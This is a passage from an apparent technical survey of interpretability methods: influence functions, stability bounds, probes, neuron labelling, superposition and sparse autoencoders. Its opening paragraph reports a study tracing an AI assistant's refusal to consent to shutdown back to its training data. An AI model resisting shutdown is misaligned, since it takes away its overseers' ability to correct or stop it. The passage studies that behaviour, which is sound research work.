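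*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which take little compute to invert. One test case was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene with a talking ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

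Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The evidence is suggestive, but they could search only a fraction of the text, and they calculated influences for the pretrained model, while the reply came from a version trained further. They also found that a passage had almost no influence if phrases related to the reply came before phrases related to the question.

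### Why the estimates differ from retraining

The derivation assumes that the empirical risk has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A deep network has many settings of the weights with equally low risk, and which one training ends up near depends on the random starting weights. Engineers also usually stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the risk may curve downwards in some directions, so researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, which is called damping. Even then, they can only approximate the inverse.

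In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues measured how much different factors contribute to the mismatch between influence estimates and the results of retraining. They trained several kinds of network, then retrained them with one random example deleted, and repeated this for 20 examples. Three factors accounted for most of the mismatch: starting the retraining from new weights instead of the trained ones, damping, and stopping before convergence. Assuming a linear response to the deletion and approximating the inverse Hessian contributed much less.

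Their reply to critics of influence functions is that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at the end of training, converged or not. Deleting $z$ then means finding the weights that minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained network's prediction. The network must do worse on $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the effects of retraining from scratch, but 0.98 with this response. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09 and 0.81.

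Whether the reply is satisfactory depends on how the attribution will be used. To find mislabelled examples, it is enough to know which ones the present network can fit only by distorting its predictions. A publisher who wants payment for a book in the training data would have to show what the model would have been like without the book, which requires retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal response, not against retraining, and expected it to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

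### Following a single training run

Even exact retraining can give a different result each time, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Comparing one run with an example to one run without it therefore mixes the example's effect with chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead defines influence as a change in the whole distribution of outputs over runs. In a simple regression problem from the paper, removing one training point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An influence score based on averages would have missed this effect. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of an example over a long training run even if the risk has many low points, which may explain why they work at all in deep networks.

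Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the randomness from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. This makes training one long, repeatable calculation, so their method can work backwards through every update to find exactly how the final output changes with the weight given to each training example. They tested it by deleting random 1 per cent subsets of the data and retraining. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Those methods predict the average over many runs, which may partly explain why they did poorly when tested on a single fixed run.

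This accuracy takes a lot of compute. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one backward calculation takes about as much compute as training the model. The calculation predicts the effect of deleting any set of examples, but only on one output, so explaining 100 outputs takes about as much compute as 100 training runs. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need to be modified first, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe. The predictions apply to one particular run. Averaging over several seeds would approximate the effect on a typical run, but would multiply the compute needed.

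In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) slightly adjust a trained model, both to make a text it has generated more likely and to make it less likely, and look for the training examples whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

### Do the top-ranked examples contain the right information?

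Most studies of language models had judged the highest-scoring examples by reading them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test instead. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence they could find that had a given property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("himself"). The models resembled GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens. If only the model trained on the full data answered a question correctly, the removed sentences as a group were responsible for the correct answer. The team then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from that group.

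The best result was 86 per cent, for sentences such as "There are few cars". Two other grammatical patterns reached at most 51 per cent and reflexive pronouns 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the other high-scoring sentences contained related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". The scores also came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and someone investigating a real output may not know which is correct.

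Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences named both places. With the version of the method that did best overall, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia named only one of the two. These results may understate how well the method worked, because the team had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, if that name was fairly rare, yet did not count them as correct answers. The filter also missed some of what the models learned from. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the filtered version still got about 400 of them right. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per condition.

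Such tests are rare partly because they take so much computing. The retraining needed to check attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, which is a good reason to choose the method before seeing the scores.

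### Stability and the generalization gap

Influence also matters in statistical learning theory. If deleting any one example hardly changes what a training procedure produces, the procedure cannot have relied much on that example's peculiarities, and it should do about as well on new cases. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff turned this idea into a theorem in 2002. Let $A_S$ be the model that the procedure produces from a training set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $A_{S\setminus i}$ the model it produces without example $i$. The procedure has uniform stability $\beta$ if

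$$|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta$$

for every training set $S$, every example $i$ and every case $z$. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(A_S)\le\hat R(A_S)+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\beta$ bounds the average generalization gap. If a new case $z'$ from the same distribution is swapped with training example $i$, the expected loss on example $i$ before the swap equals the expected loss on $z'$ after it. The average gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses on $z'$ of two models whose training sets differ in one example. Going from one training set to the other takes one deletion and one addition, each of which changes the loss by at most $\beta$. The last term allows for the gap on a particular sample being larger than average.

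A simple example is a procedure that predicts every value by the average of the training values, which all lie between 0 and 1. The loss is half the squared error, so $M$ is 0.5. Deleting one training value moves the average by at most $1/n$, so $\beta$ is at most $1/n$. With 10,000 values and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.055. If $\beta$ were 0.01, the margin would be about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 0.5. For the bound to be useful, $\beta$ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Unlike the VC bounds, this bound contains no measure of capacity, because it depends on how the procedure chooses a function rather than how many it could have chosen.

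*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that researchers have proved stable, including nearest-neighbour prediction and regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. Researchers have mostly been unable to prove the same for deep networks. The usual bounds become useless once training takes far more steps than there are examples, and many proofs require the weights to stay close after a change in the data, although very different weights can give the same function. El Harzli and colleagues study an idealized network that fits every training label exactly with the smallest possible weights. They prove that it is stable, in a slightly weaker sense that allows rare exceptions, if its early layers are stable and the next layer passes on little more than a single number. They also show that the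 network can be unstable without such a layer. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it guarantees little about the deep networks used in practice.

The definition of $\beta$ covers every possible training set, but researchers measure influence on one training set and a limited number of test cases. If retraining without one example changes some loss by 0.3, then $\beta$ is at least 0.3 for training sets of that size. Finding a thousand small influences does not establish an upper limit, because another example or dataset might produce a large one. An influence function's estimate gives a lower limit only if retraining confirms it.

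The generalization gap can be estimated by averaging the influence of each training example on its own loss. This influence is the rise in loss on an example when it is deleted and the model is retrained. In the example of the ten values, dropping 14 raises the loss on it from 40.5 to 50. By the same swapping argument, the average rise over all examples estimates the risk of a model trained on $n-1$ cases minus the empirical risk of one trained on $n$, which is nearly the generalization gap. Influence functions can approximate this average without retraining, but they may understate it. For the value 14, the formula predicts a rise of 8.1 instead of 9.5. A separate test set gives an estimate of the gap with a single training run, but does not identify the training examples that contribute most to it.

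## Finding what neurons and layers encode

Researchers often study what information a layer holds by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the layer's activations. For example, one could run the pneumonia network on several thousand X-rays, record one layer's activations for each, and train a classifier to predict which hospital each X-ray came from using only those activations. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

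Most probes are linear. For an activation vector $h$ and $K$ possible answers, a linear probe gives answer $k$ the probability

$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{a_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{a_j\cdot h+b_j}},$$

and training adjusts the vectors $a_k$ and constants $b_k$ to fit labelled examples. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy means that the layer carries information about the property and that weighted sums of the activations can extract it.

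### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is also a learned model, and a large one may be accurate because of its own capacity. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any property of the input from it, including properties the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for this problem in ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They trained probes to recognize 45 parts of speech, using 39,832 sentences that linguists had labelled. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate, and one with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was 97.3 per cent accurate.

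For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. On this control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the larger probe 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

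Testing on held-out sentences does not expose the memorization, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The test correctly estimates the probe's risk, but it does not show what the researcher wanted to know about the network. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to ten neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

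Critics have objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for this task only memorizes, whereas a word's real part of speech depends on context, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed in other tests to learn little by itself still scored 74 per cent on the control task. One likely reason is that a language model's activations identify the word, which is most of what the task requires. Some of the control accuracy therefore comes from the network rather than the probe.

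A control is useful only if it matches the shortcut the probe might take. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples for 13 language models. Probe accuracy on a three-way task had ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, and it fell to about 0.33, which is chance. This rules out some mistakes, such as test examples leaking into the training data. But labels shuffled this way follow no rule, so even a very large probe would score at chance on new examples.

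*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a more specific control. Its probes predicted whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting the step alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same step, which preserved that shortcut but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they must have detected more than the step.

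### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, a sender who knows the part of speech of every word might have to transmit these labels to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits.

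The receiver does not start with a trained probe, however. The sender therefore transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without one, at about 5.5 bits each for 45 parts of speech. Both sides train identical probes on those labels, use them for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

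where $t_i$ is the number of labels in the first $i$ of $S$ blocks and $p_i$ is the probability that a probe trained on them gives to the next block. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly and makes the total longer.

In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). But encoding the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, the figures were 515,000 and 96,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths on the lowest layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but the real labels took fewer bits with all ten.

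They also used a null model, a copy of ELMo with random weights in every layer above the lowest. On a second collection of text, a probe on the null model's first random layer recognized parts of speech with 95.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for the trained network. Random weights still mix in information from neighbouring words, which helps the probe. The difference in bits was clearer, at 294,000 for the random network and 192,000 for the trained one.

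### Encoded or used

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that a layer encodes a property. The network may never use it. For a probe that serves as a monitor this may not matter, but an explanation of the network's behaviour has to settle it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and checked whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction $w$ that it relied on from every activation vector,

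$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length 1. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the information that probes find in it by erasing that information just before the output. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 94.1 per cent. Erasing information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered this to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. A probe could also detect whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, erasing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared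 with 0.3 for removing random directions. BERT might still have used the erased information in earlier layers.

The procedure can remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, and had to remove 779 directions. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent, but removing 779 random directions lowered it further, to 4.7 per cent, so the result was not evidence that BERT used the relations. They then removed one direction for each of the 41 relations. Each direction was the difference between the relation's average activation and the average of the rest. Accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent when they removed 41 random directions. The method from *LEACE* (2023), which provably leaves nothing for a linear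 classifier to find, gave a similar result.

Removing too little is just as misleading. Researchers often delete a single probe direction and conclude from a small drop in performance that the network did not need the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores a yes-or-no value twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$, so the old probe fails but a new one can still read the value from the second copy. Whether the network's performance drops depends on which copy it was using.

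Jiang found this in small networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits so far contained an odd number of ones. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent, and new probes recovered their full accuracy. Deleting up to 100 directions in turn removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the performance above chance in nine out of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting as many random directions removed under 4 per cent. In one training run, though, a new probe did no better than chance while the network still did the task perfectly well. The network may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent.

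Erasure also depends on what the probe learned to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that it is hard to train a probe that detects one property without also using correlated ones, even when the representation encodes that property. A pneumonia probe trained on the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH would probably pick up signs of the hospital too. Erasing its directions would then remove information about both pneumonia and the hospital, and a drop in performance could come from losing either.

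### Choosing a label for a neuron

Researchers use probes to test whether a whole layer encodes a chosen property, and neuron labelling to find which property a single neuron responds to. To label a neuron, they show the network a set of images, record when the neuron is active, and compare the pattern with a list of concepts such as "dog" or "signage". They then label the neuron with the concept that matches best.

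Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that this is machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training holds the human labels fixed and searches for a function that matches them, whereas labelling a neuron holds the function fixed and searches for a human concept. The list of concepts $C$ is the hypothesis class. Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ be the true similarity between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ over the whole distribution of images, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ the similarity measured on a sample of $n$ images. If $r(\delta)$ is a margin that holds for one concept with probability at least $1-\delta$, the union bound gives

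$$\max_{c\in C}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)\big|\le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The simplest measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither is true. The union bound gives a margin of error for accuracy, as it does for any finite list of classifiers. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, we can be 95 per cent confident that every concept's measured accuracy is within $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000}$, or about 0.023, of its true accuracy. The concept with the highest measured accuracy may be 0.023 worse than measured, and the best concept 0.023 better, so the chosen concept's true accuracy is within 0.046 of the best on the list.

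The theorem does not guarantee that the best concept on the list describes the neuron well. Yan and colleagues mention a neuron in a chest X-ray model that appears to respond to cloudy patches in the lung but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the list doesn't include hospital markings, adding more images won't produce the right label. The same-distribution assumption still applies.

### Rare concepts

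Accuracy can be high for a label that is nearly always wrong when the neuron is active. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is active on 5 per cent of images and compared it with a fairly common concept and a rare one. In 10,000 images, their settings correspond to these average counts:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active, concept present | 300 | 9 |
| Neuron active, concept absent | 200 | 491 |
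| Neuron inactive, concept present | 200 | 1 |
| Neuron inactive, concept absent | 9,300 | 9,499 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| Overlap | 42.9% | 1.8% |

The rare concept is absent from 491 of the 500 images that activate the neuron, yet its accuracy is almost as high as the common concept's, because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent in most images. A concept that never occurred would have an accuracy of 95 per cent. The difference between the two concepts' accuracies is smaller than the margin of 0.023.

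Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of images with both an active neuron and the concept, divided by the number with at least one of them. It leaves out the images in the last row of counts, which have neither. This makes the sample smaller and the margin wider. With 500 images in the sample and 1,000 concepts, the margin is about 0.10, which puts the chosen concept within about 0.21 of the best. That is still narrow enough to separate 43 per cent from 2 per cent.

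The AUC has a different weakness. Its margin contains the concept's frequency $\rho$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}},$$

so for a concept present in one image in 1,000 the margin is about 0.73, too wide to be of any use. In the simulations, accuracy settled fastest for both concepts. The AUC came second for the common concept, but for the rare one it was much less reliable than overlap. Recall, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, did badly too, because it depended on only about ten images in 10,000. Accuracy can therefore be the easiest measure to estimate and still be a poor way to choose a label.

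Yan and colleagues also simulated the whole search, using 1,000 candidate concepts with frequencies from one in 10,000 to one in ten. They ran the search 1,000 times and measured how far the chosen concept fell short of the best one. The 95th percentile of this shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as the theorem predicts.

### Sets of candidate labels

In real networks, the best label for a neuron can change with the sample of images. Yan and colleagues labelled a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using samples of between 100 and 50,000 images, and got "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the sample size. They measured this instability with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new samples from the original images with replacement, so that some images appeared several times and others not at all. They labelled the neuron again on each sample, then collected labels,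 starting with the most frequent, until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The result is a set of candidate labels, which shows disagreement between runs that the top label alone would hide. For ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label came first in 79 per cent of the runs on average with an older method, Network Dissection, and 67 per cent with a newer one, CLIP-Dissect. For ConvNeXt-Base, another image classifier, the figures were 28 and 54 per cent. With Network Dissection, it took about seven labels per neuron to cover 90 per cent of the runs for ConvNeXt-Base. The extra computation was modest because the network has to process each image only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, the 100 runs added about 30 per cent to the total time.

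Yan and colleagues also guarantee, with a stated probability, that the set contains the right label, but this guarantee is less secure than their first theorem. It assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other by a fixed amount. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images happen to favour the wrong label, most of the runs will too. The sets are a good measure of how much a label depends on the particular images sampled, but the stated probability that they contain the right label is unreliable.

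### Labels written by language models

A fixed list restricts the possible labels, and people cannot write descriptions for millions of neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and to score those descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some new text, using only the description. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

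This scoring method, called simulation, takes a lot of computation because it needs a prediction for every token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two methods that need less. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the neuron. In fuzzing, the excerpts contain marked tokens, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains why it helps to use both. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its label is just "the word bank". The label would score well in fuzzing, because it matches the word that activates the neuron, but badly in detection, because it would also match texts about money.

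A language model can write almost any sentence as a label, so there is no short list of concepts to put into the union bound. Testing on fresh text solves part of this problem, because the bound for a single classifier applies to a label fixed before the test excerpts were drawn. If the score is the share of excerpts classified correctly, the margin of error with 100 excerpts and 95 per cent confidence is about 0.14 for one label, or about 0.19 for the best of 50.

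A test of a neuron's label must include text that does not activate the neuron, because a label as vague as "English text" would fit nearly every excerpt that does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether common scores get worse when labels are missing or wrong ones are added. Scores based only on highly activating inputs failed, as did the AUC and the common practice of mixing the top excerpts with a few random ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that labels based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate, and recommends describing a neuron's full range of activations.

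The scorer can also introduce errors. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge labels for the same 250 internal features of a network. They agreed on 87 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions about how a feature affects the output, and on 80 per cent of those about its overall function. A scorer may also do well without using the label, by guessing from the form of the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) therefore includes a scorer trained with the label left blank. Any success without the label comes from the scorer itself, so this control serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random parts of speech.

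These tests measure how well a label predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this limitation and also found that scores fell as the labelled models got larger. Many neurons responded to five or six apparently unrelated things, so no short label could describe them well.

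## Splitting activations into features

Polysemantic neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah's group studied in its work on circuits. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle to that work, because nobody can follow a circuit whose parts have no clear meaning.

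A neuron can be polysemantic for more than one reason. Suppose a network represents "dog" with strength $x_1$ and "guitar" with strength $x_2$, and two of its neurons have the activations $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Both neurons respond to dogs and guitars, but adding their activations gives $2x_1$ and subtracting them gives $2x_2$. The network has as many neurons as features, but the features lie along directions that don't align with single neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to overlap. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the terms as synonyms, because superposition is only one possible explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

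### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether superposition can occur at all by training tiny networks on artificial data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input was a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. A strength was zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct it:

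$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $b$ is a list of constants, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimized $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance that Elhage and colleagues assigned to feature $i$.

In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, it stored the five most important features at right angles and discarded the rest. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser, and their directions overlapped. At first it arranged them in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

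An example with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Let $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$, and let $p=1-S$ be the chance that a feature is active. If only the first feature is active, $h=x_1$ and the network correctly reconstructs $x_1$ and 0. If only the second is active, $h$ is negative and the reconstruction is again exact. Errors arise only when both are active, and the expected loss is $p^2/3$. Storing one feature and always guessing the average of the other gives a loss of $p/3-p^2/4$. When both features are always active, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.333, compared with 0.083 for dropping a feature. When each is active a tenth of the time, sharing gives 0.003 and dropping gives 0.031. Without the ReLU, the network would reconstruct the second feature as $-x_1$ whenever only the first was active, so sharing would have no advantage over dropping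 a feature.

Elhage and colleagues found regular shapes in these arrangements. Five sparse features in two dimensions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. In larger networks whose features were all equally important, the features split into small groups at right angles to one another, and the directions within each group formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. The experiments show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where nobody knows what the features are and many of them, such as "dog" and "fur", tend to occur together.

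### What compressed sensing can recover

Recovering features from a smaller number of activations is an old problem in signal processing. Compressed sensing recovers a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, at most $k$ of them non-zero, from a shorter list of $m$ measurements $h=Ax$. The measurements determine $x$ if no set of $2k$ columns of $A$ contains a column that is a weighted sum of the others. If two different lists of this kind gave the same measurements, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and multiplying it by $A$ would give zero, which the condition rules out.

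Trying every possible set of $k$ entries would take far too long, so in practice one looks for the $x$ with the smallest $\sum_i|x_i|$ among those that fit the measurements. This is the same sum that the lasso penalizes. If the entries of $A$ are random, about

$$2k\ln(n/k)+\tfrac54k$$

measurements are enough to recover a given $x$ with high probability. For a million possible features with 100 active at a time, that is about 2,000. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore carry a million features, provided that their directions are as well spread out as random ones.

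Recovery fails when too many features are active. In the pentagon example, suppose the first and third features are both active with strength 1. Their directions lie 72 degrees to either side of the second feature's, so their sum is the same point that the second feature would produce alone with strength of about 0.62. Anyone looking for the sparsest explanation would wrongly conclude that only the second feature was active.

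Compressed sensing also assumes that $A$ is known. Nobody knows the feature directions in a trained language model, or how many there are, so researchers must estimate the directions and the strengths together from a large collection of activations. This problem is called sparse coding or dictionary learning. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes and obtained small striped patches like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Mathematicians have proved that enough data identifies the directions under certain conditions. One condition is that the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, which is still a hypothesis for language models.

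### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does this kind of estimation. Researchers choose one layer of a trained model, run the model on a large amount of text, and record the layer's activation vector $h$ at each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns $h$ into a much longer list of strengths, and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

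$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to minimize

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

while the weights of the language model stay fixed. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Each column of $W_d$ has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

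After training, each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at a given token. People or a language model label each feature by reading the passages where $z_j$ is largest. Researchers can also change $z_j$, put the altered activation vector back into the model being studied and observe how its output changes.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature has a true strength of $a$, the loss is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. The penalty can also favour merging features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have directions at right angles and often occur together with strength 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$ if the autoencoder represents them separately, but only $1.41\lambda$ if it uses a single "red triangle" feature of strength $\sqrt2$. Newer designs replace the penalty. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number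 of the largest strengths at each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders set a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Both largely correct the underestimation, but merging "red" and "triangle" still lets them use fewer active features.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the vector that leaves a layer's neurons from the vector that enters them. It therefore imitates the layer's computation instead of copying its activations. This lets researchers work out from the weights how strongly one feature feeds into a feature in a later layer. Anthropic has used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map the path from a prompt to an output. But a transcoder can produce the right vectors in a different way from the neurons it replaces.

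### Features in large language models

In 2023 a team at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and obtained about 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A human rater scored the features and the neurons from 0 to 14 for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not guess what the neuron responded to.

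The following year, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This experiment is better evidence than a convincing label because it tests the feature's effect on the output. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* returned to the original image network and split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

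### Where the features fall short

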